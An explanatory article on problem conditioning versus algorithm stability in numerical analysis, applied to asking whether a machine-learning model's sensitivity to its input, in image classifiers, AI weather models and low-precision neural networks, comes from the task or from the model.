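# Problem conditioning and algorithm stability: whether a model's sensitivity to its input comes from the task or from the model

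## Conditioning, backward error and stability in numerical analysis

Numerical analysis studies how to compute answers to continuous problems, such as solving equations or evaluating functions, on machines that keep only a limited number of digits. Almost every such answer contains some error. When the error is large, numerical analysts consider two possible sources. The problem may be ill-conditioned, meaning that a tiny change in the data changes the correct answer a lot. Or the method of calculation may be unstable, meaning that it adds errors of its own even though the problem is not sensitive. *Conditioning versus stability*, a set of course notes, makes the usual distinction between conditioning as a property of the problem and stability as a property of the implementation.

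Machine-learning systems sometimes change their answers abruptly when someone alters the input very slightly. This raises a similar question, whether the right answer also changes or only the system's does. Numerical analysts have terms for these two possibilities, and the terms are easiest to learn in arithmetic with rounding, where they arose.

A computer working in double precision, the common 64-bit format, keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits. Each addition, multiplication or division returns the exact result times a factor 1 + δ, where the magnitude of δ is at most the unit roundoff, roughly 10⁻¹⁶. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids this error but is much slower. Urschel (2025), in *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination*, solved 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns both ways. Rounded arithmetic took about ten milliseconds and gave a relative error near 4 × 10⁻¹³. Exact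 arithmetic took almost forty minutes, and the first entry of the solution was a fraction whose numerator and denominator each needed more than 3,200 bits. People therefore use rounded arithmetic, and they need to know when rounding will make the answer inaccurate.

### Condition number

Write f for the function that takes the data x to the right answer f(x). The condition number of f at x is the largest factor by which f magnifies a small change in its input there. If x is a single number and one measures both changes in absolute terms, this factor is the slope, |f′(x)|. Relative changes are usually more useful, because a computer's rounding errors are relative, and the relative condition number is

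κ(x) = |x · f′(x) / f(x)|.

The absolute and relative condition numbers of a problem can differ greatly. At x = 1.0001, the natural logarithm has a slope of about 1, so its absolute condition number is also about 1. But log x is only about 0.0001 there, so its relative condition number, 1/|log x|, is about 10,000. An error of one part in a million in x therefore causes an error of about one percent in log x.

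When the data and the answer consist of many numbers, a norm measures the size of each vector as a single number, such as its largest entry in absolute value. Nick Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) defines the condition number in general as the largest relative change in f(x) that a relative change of at most ε in x can cause, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. This describes the worst direction of change, so many individual changes have less effect. The condition number depends on the input and the norm as well as on f.

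Consider the pair of equations

x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001,

whose solution is x = 1, y = 1. Change the last number to 2.0002. Subtracting one equation from the other now leaves 0.0001y = 0.0002, so y = 2 and x = 0. A change of one part in 20,000 on the right-hand side has moved the solution by 100 percent. All of this arithmetic is exact, so no algorithm is to blame. Each equation describes a line, and the lines are nearly parallel; the textbook *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis* illustrates how far the crossing point of two such lines slides when either of them shifts or tilts a little.

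For a system with coefficient matrix A, the condition number is κ(A) = ‖A‖ · ‖A⁻¹‖, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If a vector's size is measured by its largest entry in absolute value, the matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. Here A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001), so ‖A‖ = 2.0001. Its inverse has the rows (10001, −10000) and (−10000, 10000), so ‖A⁻¹‖ = 20,001. The product is about 40,004. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 produced only half of that magnification. Moving the two right-hand sides in opposite directions, to 2.0001 and 2.0000, produces the full magnification and changes the solution to (3.0001, −1).

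The condition number grows without limit as the matrix approaches one for which the system has no unique solution. Whether 40,000 is large depends on the data. With exact coefficients and double precision, losing between four and five digits still leaves about eleven. If the right-hand sides are measurements good to four digits, the same loss leaves no reliable digits in the computed x and y.

### Forward and backward error

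The forward error of an answer is its distance from the right answer. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the given answer exactly right. Suppose a program returns (0, 2) for the original pair of equations. The forward error is 100 percent, but (0, 2) solves the system exactly if 2.0001 is changed to 2.0002. If only the right-hand sides may change, the relative backward error is therefore 0.00005. As Higham notes in *What Is Backward Error?* (2020), an answer whose backward error is no larger than the uncertainty of the data is as good as anyone can expect. If the measurement of 2.0001 could have been off by 0.0001, then (0, 2) is consistent with the data.

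A short derivation connects the two errors. Let ŷ be the answer given and Δx the smallest input change for which f(x + Δx) = ŷ. Over a short distance a smooth function is almost a straight line, so

ŷ − f(x) = f(x + Δx) − f(x) ≈ f′(x) · Δx.

Dividing by f(x), and both multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by x, gives

(ŷ − f(x)) / f(x) ≈ [x · f′(x) / f(x)] · (Δx / x).

The left-hand side is the relative forward error, the bracket is the condition number up to sign, and Δx / x is the relative backward error. With vectors the change Δx need not point in the worst direction, so the equality becomes an upper bound:

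forward error ≲ condition number × backward error.

The bound neglects terms of the order of the backward error squared, so it is reliable only when the backward error is small. For the answer (0, 2), the bound is 40,004 × 0.00005, or about 2, and the actual forward error is 1.

The bound splits the error into a factor from the problem and a factor from the method. A method is backward stable if the backward error of its answers is always at most a modest multiple of the unit roundoff. In double precision, the forward error of such a method is at most a modest multiple of κ × 10⁻¹⁶. An error far above that level indicates that the method is at fault. The online textbook chapter *Stability* likewise defines instability as error beyond what the conditioning can explain.

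Measuring a backward error requires deciding which quantities may vary. In *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), Higham gives the example of cos(3x² + 2), where the 3 and the 2 could be treated as fixed constants or as data like x. The condition number and the backward error both depend on this choice.

An answer can also have a tiny backward error and still be useless. The mathematician Paul Olum once challenged the physicist Richard Feynman to find the tangent of 10¹⁰⁰. A set of lecture notes, also titled *Stability* (2025), uses the story as an exercise. The problem's condition number exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. Double precision gives −0.41, while a calculation with 500 bits gives 0.40. Because the tangent takes every real value within each interval of length π, any real number Feynman named would have been the exact tangent of a number extremely close to 10¹⁰⁰ in relative terms.

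### A well-conditioned problem and a bad formula

The quadratic x² − (10⁶ + 10⁻⁶)x + 1 has roots 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶, which are far apart, and neither is sensitive to the coefficients. The small root is approximately the constant term divided by the size of the middle coefficient, so changing either coefficient by one percent changes the root by about one percent.

The quadratic formula is x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. Here −b is 1000000.000001 and the square root is 999999.999999. Adding them and halving gives the large root accurately. For the small root, the formula subtracts them, and nearly all the leading digits cancel. Each number has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible relative to a million but serious relative to their difference, 0.000002. The chapter *Stability* reports that this calculation gives 1.00000761 × 10⁻⁶ in double precision, which has about five correct digits,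 compared with sixteen for the large root.

The condition number of subtraction, f(x) = x − c, is |x / (x − c)|, as the companion chapter *Problems and conditioning* derives. Here it is about 5 × 10¹¹, enough to destroy eleven digits. An algorithm is a chain of small problems, and some of them can be ill-conditioned even when the overall problem is well-conditioned. The product of the quadratic's two roots is c/a, where c is now the constant term, so one can compute the large root x₁ by the school formula and then the small one as c / (a·x₁). This is equivalent to using the school formula for both roots in exact arithmetic, but the expression for the small root contains only multiplication and division, and it returns 10⁻⁶ correct to every stored digit.

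The small root is well-conditioned when each coefficient's change is measured relative to that coefficient. Higham gives a formula for polynomial roots that instead measures every change relative to the largest coefficient, here about a million. By that measure the small root has a condition number of about 10⁶, because a change that is small relative to a million can be much larger than the constant term, 1. Rounding would then explain an error near 10⁻¹⁰. The school formula's error is closer to 10⁻⁵, so the formula is unstable by either measure, but in a less extreme case the choice of norm could determine whether the error is attributed to the problem or to the algorithm.

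### Four combinations and their remedies

A method can be stable or unstable whether the problem is well or ill conditioned. In the table, "stable" means that the error is never much larger than the condition number accounts for.

| Problem | Method | What to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-conditioned | Stable | An accurate answer | None |
| Well-conditioned | Unstable | Possibly a large error without any cause in the problem | A different method |
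| Ill-conditioned | Stable | Possibly a large error, which the conditioning explains | Better data or a better formulation; more digits if the data are exact |
| Ill-conditioned | Unstable | Errors from both sources | A stable method, and then the remedies for ill-conditioning |

You can't tell from a wrong answer alone which row of the table it belongs to. The chapter *Stability* shows how to find out, using a polynomial with single roots at −2, −1, 3 and 6 and a double root at 1. A standard root-finding program recovered the four single roots with relative errors near 10⁻¹⁵. It returned the double root as two separate numbers, each off by about 10⁻⁸, which is roughly ten million times worse. Multiplying the computed roots back together produced a polynomial whose coefficients matched the original ones to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This backward error was tiny, so the method was sound and the larger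 error came from the double root. At a double root, the graph touches the axis without crossing it. If rounding shifts the graph by a small amount η, the roots move by roughly the square root of η, so a shift of 10⁻¹⁶ moves them by about 10⁻⁸.

The remedy for ill-conditioning depends on whether the data are exact. If they are, computing with more digits is enough. Demmel (2023), in *A Tutorial on Numerical Stability*, describes iterative refinement, which uses extra precision only where it is needed. One solves Ax = b approximately, computes the residual r = b − Ax in higher precision, solves Ad = r for a correction d, adds d to x, and repeats. This converges to the true solution as long as κ(A) times the unit roundoff stays below about 1. If the data come from measurement, extra digits cannot remove the effect of measurement error. Alan Turing (1948), in *Rounding-Off Errors in Matrix Processes*,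 considered fitting a fourth-degree polynomial to values at 25 points in the plane. When the points all lie in a small region, the equations are certain to be ill-conditioned, and Turing thought that repairing such equations would always take considerable liaison between the experimenter and the "computer".

The same paper shows that the way people write down a problem can make it ill-conditioned. Turing took the equations 1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2, and replaced the first with the sum of the second and one-hundredth of the first. The new pair has the same solution, but its two equations are nearly identical, and one of Turing's own measures of conditioning rises from about 1.9 to about 188. If the task is to solve the original pair, the added sensitivity comes from the method, because the rewriting was a bad step. For someone who receives only the rewritten pair, with coefficients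 already rounded, it is part of the problem. Turing wrote that a matrix that a simple rescaling would improve remains ill-conditioned until someone notices this and rescales it.

The usual way to repair an unstable method is to avoid the step that inflates the errors. Gaussian elimination solves linear equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until a single unknown remains. At each stage it divides by a coefficient called the pivot, and a very small pivot inflates the numbers in all later steps. Partial pivoting reorders the equations so that the pivot is the largest coefficient available in its column. Demmel gives the worst case for n equations, in which intermediate numbers can still grow by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, enough to ruin the answer. This almost never happens, and Urschel notes that MATLAB, Julia and Python all use the method by default for systems without special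 structure. Numerical analysts accept its instability on rare inputs because it is fast and works well on the inputs they meet.

### Stable without being backward stable

Backward stability requires an answer that is exactly right for some nearby input. Some calculations cannot meet this requirement even though their answers are very accurate. For example, when a computer evaluates f(x) = x + 1 at x = 10⁻²⁰, it returns 1, with a relative forward error of about 10⁻²⁰. But 1 is exactly right only for x = 0, and changing the input from 10⁻²⁰ to 0 is a relative backward error of 100 percent.

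More often the obstacle is that the output contains more numbers than the input. The outer product of two vectors with n entries each is an n × n table of all the products of their entries. In the exact table, every row is a multiple of every other row. A computer rounds the n² products separately, which breaks this pattern, so in general the computed table is not the exact outer product of any pair of vectors. No backward error exists in that case, although every entry is correct to the last digit or so. The lecture notes give a similar example. After rounding, the pair (cos θ, sin θ) for an angle θ falls slightly off the unit circle, so no angle gives that pair exactly.

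Numerical analysts therefore also use weaker notions of stability. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* calls a method forward stable if its forward error is never much more than the condition number times the unit roundoff, the accuracy a backward stable method guarantees. A method with mixed stability gives almost the right answer for slightly changed data. Every backward stable method is forward stable, by the product bound, but the converse is false. A standard counterexample is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a variant of Gaussian elimination that clears the unknowns both above and below each pivot.

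### How the ideas arose

These notions took shape in the 1940s, when mathematicians doubted that machines could solve large systems of equations by elimination. The statistician Harold Hotelling had argued that solving n equations requires n·log₁₀4 extra digits to guard against rounding, or about 60 digits for 100 equations. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine gave the first substantial reply in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947). They concluded that inverting matrices with 15, 50 and 150 rows by machine usually loses about 8, 10 and 12 digits respectively, whereas Hotelling's rule gives 90 for the largest.

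Von Neumann and Goldstine also distinguished four sources of error: theories that simplify reality, parameters taken from imperfect observations, finite procedures that approximate infinite ones, and rounding by the machine. They called the question of how far observational errors can shift the result the "mathematical stability of the problem", so "stability" then covered what numerical analysts now call conditioning. They stressed that replacing a problem with a close approximation can add sensitivity. Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy had shown this in 1928 for a wave-like equation of fluid motion. The equation is usually stable, but its step-by-step approximation is unstable, however fine the steps, unless the steps in space are large enough relative to the steps in time.

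Turing's paper appeared the following year and also found the errors of elimination to be moderate in normal cases. It contains the first known use of the term "condition number", according to Higham's *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (2019). The term "ill-conditioned" was older, and Turing remarked that people sometimes used it merely as a term of abuse. An electrical calculating machine that Mallock described in 1933 gave a sharp whistle when ill-conditioned equations kept it from settling.

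James Wilkinson, who worked with Turing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, encountered backward error before there was a general theory of it. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (1970), he recalled solving twelve equations on a desk calculator during the war. The figures lost during the calculation suggested that at most six digits of the solution were right. Yet when he put the solution back into the equations, both sides agreed to ten figures in all twelve. His answers were the exact solution for right-hand sides that differed only in the tenth figure. After the war, Wilkinson, Turing and two colleagues solved a system of eighteen equations with the same outcome, although Turing had expected the attempt to fail.

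According to Hammarling and Higham, Wilkinson turned this experience into a general tool only later, during work on eigenvalues with the Pilot ACE computer, when a procedure with a reputation for extreme instability kept producing very small residuals. They add that Wilkinson credited von Neumann and Goldstine with the first backward error analysis. In 1966, John Rice supplied the other half of the theory, a way to define a condition number for a wide class of problems beyond matrices.

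### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It passes its input, such as the pixel brightnesses of a picture, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the desired answers on a collection of examples. A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog"; a neural network can do this by scoring every label and selecting the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to alter a model's output. For example, changing the pixels of a cat picture too slightly for a person to notice might make the classifier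 output "dog". The person choosing the perturbation searches for the most damaging direction, and a condition number likewise measures sensitivity in the worst direction. However, the correct label for the changed picture is still "cat", whereas the correct answer for the two nearly parallel lines moved with the data.

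## The task, the trained model and the computation

Anyone who objects that a classifier should have kept the label "cat" is comparing it with a rule that assigns the right label to every picture. Call this rule the task function, f. The trained model, m, is the function that the learned weights define, as if a machine could evaluate it with exact arithmetic. A real processor rounds, so it returns something slightly different, the computed output m̂(x). When the outputs are numbers, the error of the final answer splits in two:

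m̂(x) − f(x) = [m̂(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f(x)].

The difference between m̂ and m is rounding error. The difference between m and f is the error that remains after training, which can come from too few examples, wrong labels, an unsuitable kind of network or an incomplete training run.

Whether a trained model m counts as the problem or the algorithm depends on what it is compared with. It is the algorithm when compared with the task f, and its backward error at x is the smallest Δx for which f(x + Δx) = m(x). If the model is instead compared with its own rounded evaluation, it becomes the problem, and the program that evaluates it is the algorithm. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, and near 80 square metres its prediction rises by 50,000 euros per square metre, while the right price rises by 5,000. For a buyer, this steepness is a fault of the model. An engineer who moves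 the model to cheaper hardware has to reproduce the steepness and can only decide how many digits the calculation needs.

### What a network's condition number measures

Papers that define a condition number for neural networks usually apply the general definition with the network in place of the problem. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) does this and proves that the network's condition number is at most the product of the condition numbers of its weight matrices, times a factor for the nonlinear functions between them. Existing methods for training a digit-recognition network with 80 percent of its parameters removed sharply increased the condition numbers of its weight matrices. To keep this bound low, the paper introduces a training method that keeps the largest and smallest factors by which each matrix stretches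 its inputs nearly equal, which made compressed networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations.

This definition doesn't involve the right answer. A network that returned the same nonzero scores for every picture would be useless, but its condition number would be zero, the lowest possible value.

In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) measured a similar quantity on two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. For each of 16,500 photographs, they used the DeepFool attack to find a small perturbation that changed the network's label, then divided the relative change in the network's scores by the relative change in the pixels. The largest ratio was about 651 for AlexNet and 825 for VGG-19, and the averages were about 100 and 117. They wanted to work out how many digits the input needs, and for that purpose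 the trained model is the problem whose conditioning matters. But both networks sort the same photographs into the same categories, so if the ratios described the task, they should be the same for both.

Even a condition number computed for the model can be only weakly related to how easily an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Ink* (2023), a study of attacks on image classifiers, compared the condition number at each image with the size of the perturbation that changed the label. The correlations were only −0.33 and −0.34 when it measured changes relative to each pixel's own value. This is probably because a condition number describes the response to vanishingly small changes, whereas a label flips only after a change of some definite size. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the ratio of a single weight matrix's largest stretch to its smallest.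 Multiplying the matrix by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, although the layer then responds 100 times as strongly in absolute terms.

### Excess sensitivity implies an error

To bring the task back in, let e(x) = m(x) − f(x) be the model's error at x. For any two inputs x and x′, rearranging gives

m(x′) − m(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)].

The model's response to the change equals the task's response plus the change in the model's error. By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

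|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |e(x)| + |e(x′)|.

If the outputs are vectors, a norm replaces the absolute value. Excess sensitivity is how much more the model's output changes than the right answer does, and the inequality shows that it is at most the sum of the errors at x and x′. If the right answer moves by 0.1 and the model's answer moves by 2.1, the errors add up to at least 2, so the model is off by at least 1 at one of the inputs. We can't tell which one from the inequality, but we can apply it knowing only how far apart the right answers are.

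A test set can miss excess sensitivity, even though such sensitivity always involves an ordinary error. Test inputs are usually drawn at random from the same source as the training data, and the wrong answer may occur at an input that this source almost never produces. If a model errs on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 inputs has a 99 percent chance of containing no error. Someone who constructs an adversarial perturbation searches for such inputs directly, and so can find them even though they are rare.

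A model can have a large error without any excess sensitivity. For example, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still responds to every change in temperature by the right amount.

The same reasoning applies to labels, although they cannot be subtracted. If f(x) = f(x′) and m(x) ≠ m(x′), at least one of the model's labels is wrong. Researchers do not always make this comparison. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful adversarial perturbation in use. All three use the model's label for the changed input, but one compares it with the model's label for the original input, another with the correct label for the original input, and the third with the correct label for the changed input.

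The choice of definition matters even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose a rule on two bits returns "true" only if both are 1, and a classifier computes exactly this rule. Flipping one bit of the input (1, 1) changes the classifier's answer from "true" to "false". This counts as a successful attack if the new answer is compared with the original label or the original truth, even though the new answer is correct. Comparison with the truth at the changed input avoids this error, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it for that reason. The definitions agree if the classifier is right at the original input and no permitted change alters the right label. For larger rules of the same kind, Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions can give significantly different figures for robustness. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the changed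 inputs usually have no labels, which is a drawback of the recommended definition, and uses comparison with the original label instead.

### A small error with a steep slope

A model can be much steeper than its task even if its errors are small everywhere. For example, the task f(x) = x has slope 1, while the slope of the model m(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) reaches 11, yet the model's error never exceeds 0.01. The backward error is the same size because the task returns its input unchanged, so m(x) is exactly the right answer for the input x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which lies within 0.01 of x. The model is therefore backward stable if a backward error of 0.01 is acceptable.

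The task has slope 1 everywhere. The slope of the model is

m′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x),

which varies between −9 and 11. Moving the input from 0 to 0.001 moves the output from 0 to about 0.0094, more than nine times as far. The same step taken from x = 0.00314 moves the output from 0.0032 down to −0.0043, which is the wrong direction.

The excess becomes unimportant over longer distances. By the triangle inequality, a step of length d changes the model's output by at most d + 0.02. A step of 1 is therefore magnified by at most 1.02, but for a step of 0.001 the bound allows a factor of 21. Backward stability limits the error, and therefore the response to large changes, but it does not limit the local slope. For example, x + 10⁻⁶ sin(10⁹x) has an error of at most one millionth, but its ripple is a million times finer and its slope reaches 1,001.

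Limiting the error's slope requires an assumption about how sharply the error can bend. If a function on the whole real line never exceeds ε in absolute value, and its second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, then its slope is at most √(2εM), by an inequality of Landau and Hadamard. In the example, ε is 0.01 and M is 10,000, so the error's slope is at most about 14, and it reaches 10. Fitting a network to examples does not by itself guarantee a useful bound M.

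Whether the ripple matters depends on how the model is used. The model is accurate enough for someone who needs values to within 0.01. But its slope is negative on about 47 percent of the line, so someone who uses it to rank nearly equal inputs, or to decide which way to adjust an input, would often be wrong. Rounded arithmetic also produces jagged functions, but in double precision the jaggedness usually affects only digits far beyond those anyone uses.

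### Other meanings of "stability"

Machine-learning papers also use the word "stability" for changes to things other than the input.

| What changes | What one compares | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Right answers before and after | Conditioning of the task |
| Input | The trained model's outputs before and after | Robustness, or stability to perturbations |
| Rounding during evaluation | Computed output and trained model | Numerical stability |
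| One training example | Models trained with and without it | Algorithmic stability |
| Weights | The network's outputs before and after | Stability of learning |

Algorithmic stability is a concept from learning theory, and Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave the standard account of it in 2002. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training example changes the resulting model's loss, its penalty for a wrong answer, by at most β at every input. They proved that if β is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a model's average loss on its training data is close to its average loss on new data from the same source. This definition only covers changes to the training data, so the trained model can still be very sensitive to its input. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has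 β = 0, the smallest possible value, but the function's slope reaches 11.

Stability of learning concerns how much training changes the weights at each step. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) starts with a simple network that has two weights, f(x) = a · b · x. If both weights change by one percent, the output changes by at most 2.01 percent. With a hundred weights multiplied in a row, one-percent changes could alter the output by as much as 170 percent.

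### Models that respond too little

A model can also be less sensitive than its task. If the right answer changes more between two inputs than the model's answer does, the difference between the two changes is at most the sum of the model's errors at those inputs, again by the triangle inequality. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) similarly divided the errors of image classifiers into too much sensitivity to irrelevant changes and too little sensitivity to relevant ones, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

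Weather forecasting is a good test because the atmosphere itself is very sensitive. The task function maps the atmosphere's current state to its state hours or days later, and *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) describes AI weather models as learned approximations of this function. Tiny differences grow quickly in thunderstorms and other areas of rising moist air, then spread to larger weather systems. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it implies that even almost perfect observations would not allow detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks.

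Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed past weather, with ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics. Each model made five forecasts from slightly different starting states, and Selz and Craig tracked the variance of the winds among the five. When the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement uncertainty, the models broadly agreed. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, the variance in ICON rose sharply within hours. In Pangu-Weather it only tripled in three days, ending up about 100,000 times too small, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 300 in wind speed. Yet Pangu-Weather's three-day wind forecasts were marginally the most accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have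 detected the missing sensitivity.

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. The reconstructed states contain errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny differences in the experiment, so the data contain no record of how such differences grow. Nobody can observe the true response either, because that would require a second, almost identical Earth. The most detailed version of ICON, with a 2.5-kilometre grid, therefore served as the substitute for the task function.

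Three years later, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test with six AI models, and none reproduced the effect consistently. Four showed faster early growth, but it occurred evenly across the globe instead of following the rain. Three of those four could run on an ordinary processor (CPU) as well as on the graphics processors (GPUs) normally used for AI. On the CPU, the fast growth vanished in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the spread in GraphCast fell to about a fifth of its GPU value. The weights were the same on both machines, so the fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM came from the computation and not from the trained model, probably because GPU rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences under study. Anyone who tested these models only on a GPU could have mistaken rounding errors for a sensitivity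 learned from weather data.

Two further studies later in 2026 complicated these findings. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in 24-hour and 1-hour steps. The 1-hour version showed rapid error growth resembling the butterfly effect, but its forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. They found the same trade-off in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than those of a network trained only on sparse records of the slow variables. They argue that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of small-scale motion without the rapid error growth that motion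 causes.

This result makes it unclear which task function to use. Many different states of the atmosphere look the same once small-scale detail is gone, but they develop differently, so the later weather isn't strictly a function of such a coarse input. The forecast with the lowest average error may therefore respond far less than the atmosphere would. Pangu-Weather is clearly too insensitive as a copy of the atmosphere, but its sensitivity may be about right for a forecaster working from coarse data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreement with a numerical model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. They also do not claim that the 1-hour version has the real butterfly effect, since its fastest growth did not reliably occur where it was raining.

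Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that use random numbers to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but the clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began too close together and did not spread apart. The other three models began with about as much spread as that scale allows, so their spread could grow very little. Because the spread came from random numbers inside the models rather than from changed inputs, this is a less direct test of sensitivity.

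Even the two-week limit on weather forecasts is somewhat disputed. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted the starting states of past forecasts until an AI model reproduced the weather that followed, and obtained useful forecasts for at least 33 days. Such starting states therefore exist for the model, but finding them required knowing the outcome. The same starting states helped a different weather model less, so part of the adjustment probably compensated for the first model's errors.

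People can check the right answer for many image classification tasks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows a tradeoff between two kinds of error that small changes to an input can cause. In the more familiar kind, the classifier's label changes although the meaning of the input hardly does. In the other, the right label changes but the classifier keeps its old one. Suppose a few altered pixels turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. A classifier built to keep its label under every change of that size will give both images the same label, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

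### Tasks without a given task function

All of these comparisons assume that someone knows the right answer, or at least how far it moves when the input changes. But people often train a model because they have no formula for the right answer, and some questions have several defensible answers. "Excess sensitivity" has no meaning where nothing can replace the task function, though in many cases there is a partial substitute.

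The easiest way to decide the right label for a changed input is to assume that the label stays the same under every change below a certain size. Most tests of robustness do this, and it works if the size is small enough. If it is too large, a classifier scores better by ignoring changes that alter the right label. One could replace pixel differences with a measure of distance under which two images with the same right label are always closer together than two with different labels, but constructing it would be at least as hard as solving the task. With such a measure and one labelled example of each category, one could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example. Asking people to label the changed inputs avoids the assumption, but it takes time and the labellers disagree on some inputs.

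A known relation between inputs can expose some excess sensitivity even without correct answers to compare with, because the triangle inequality needs only the change in the correct answer. For example, converting an invoice from euros to cents must multiply the total by 100, whatever the total is, and shifting an X-ray image sideways by one pixel should not change the diagnosis. This works only for input changes whose effect on the correct answer is known.

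In the physical sciences, a simulation can stand in for the task function, as in ICON. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) explains why equations of physical mechanisms suit this purpose better than a statistical fit. The equations also predict what happens when someone intervenes in the system, whereas a statistical model is reliable only while conditions stay the same. In the paper's example, the number of storks predicts birth rates in European countries reasonably well, but adding storks to a country would not produce more babies. A model should respond to the stork count if its task is to estimate a country's birth rate, but the same response is excess sensitivity if the task is to predict the effect of releasing storks. A task function must therefore specify what kind of change to the input it covers.

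Researchers can also generate the data themselves, for example by drawing each category of points from a known probability distribution. They can then calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error rate, and use it as the reference at every input. The reference is exact, but the data are artificial, so extending the results to photographs or text requires a separate argument.

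## Rounding errors inside a trained network

Running the same weights at higher precision always gives a reference for measuring the rounding error in a trained model's output, without the need to label new images or find a simulator. The definitions of numerical analysis apply unchanged, with the trained model m as the problem and its rounded evaluation m̂ as the algorithm's answer.

In double precision the rounding error is usually negligible, but large language models run on far fewer digits. Their usual number format, bfloat16, takes 16 bits and has a unit roundoff of 1/256, or about 0.0039, so it keeps two to three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows with three numbers that rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives 1.0078, because the exact sum, 1.0043, falls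 between the neighboring bfloat16 numbers 1 and 1.0078 and is closer to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1.

### Treating rounding errors as changes to the weights

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, worked out the backward error for networks made of successive layers. Before a layer applies its nonlinear rule, called the activation function, it computes sums such as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with weights a and inputs x. A machine that rounds returns

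[a₁x₁(1 + δ₁) + a₂x₂(1 + δ₂)](1 + δ₃).

The computed sum is the exact result for the weights a₁(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₃) and a₂(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃), each of which differs from the true weight by a fraction of at most about 2u, where u is the unit roundoff. Changing only the inputs generally can't account for the rounding errors, because the layer multiplies the same inputs by many rows of weights and each row has its own errors.

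Beuzeville and colleagues therefore count the weights as data, along with the input. The backward error of a computed output is the smallest ε for which changing every weight and every input number by at most a fraction ε of its own size makes the output exactly right. The condition number has to allow the same changes. If a₁, a₂ and so on now stand for all the weights and input numbers together, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the outputs, it is

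κ = the largest value, over all outputs yᵢ, of (Σⱼ |aⱼ · ∂yᵢ/∂aⱼ|) / |yᵢ|.

For a chain of two weights, y = a · b · x, each of the three factors contributes 1, so κ is 3. Cancellation can make κ much larger. A unit with weights 1 and −1 and inputs 1.00 and 0.99 returns 0.01, and its κ is 3.98 / 0.01, or 398.

### Worst-case and typical bounds

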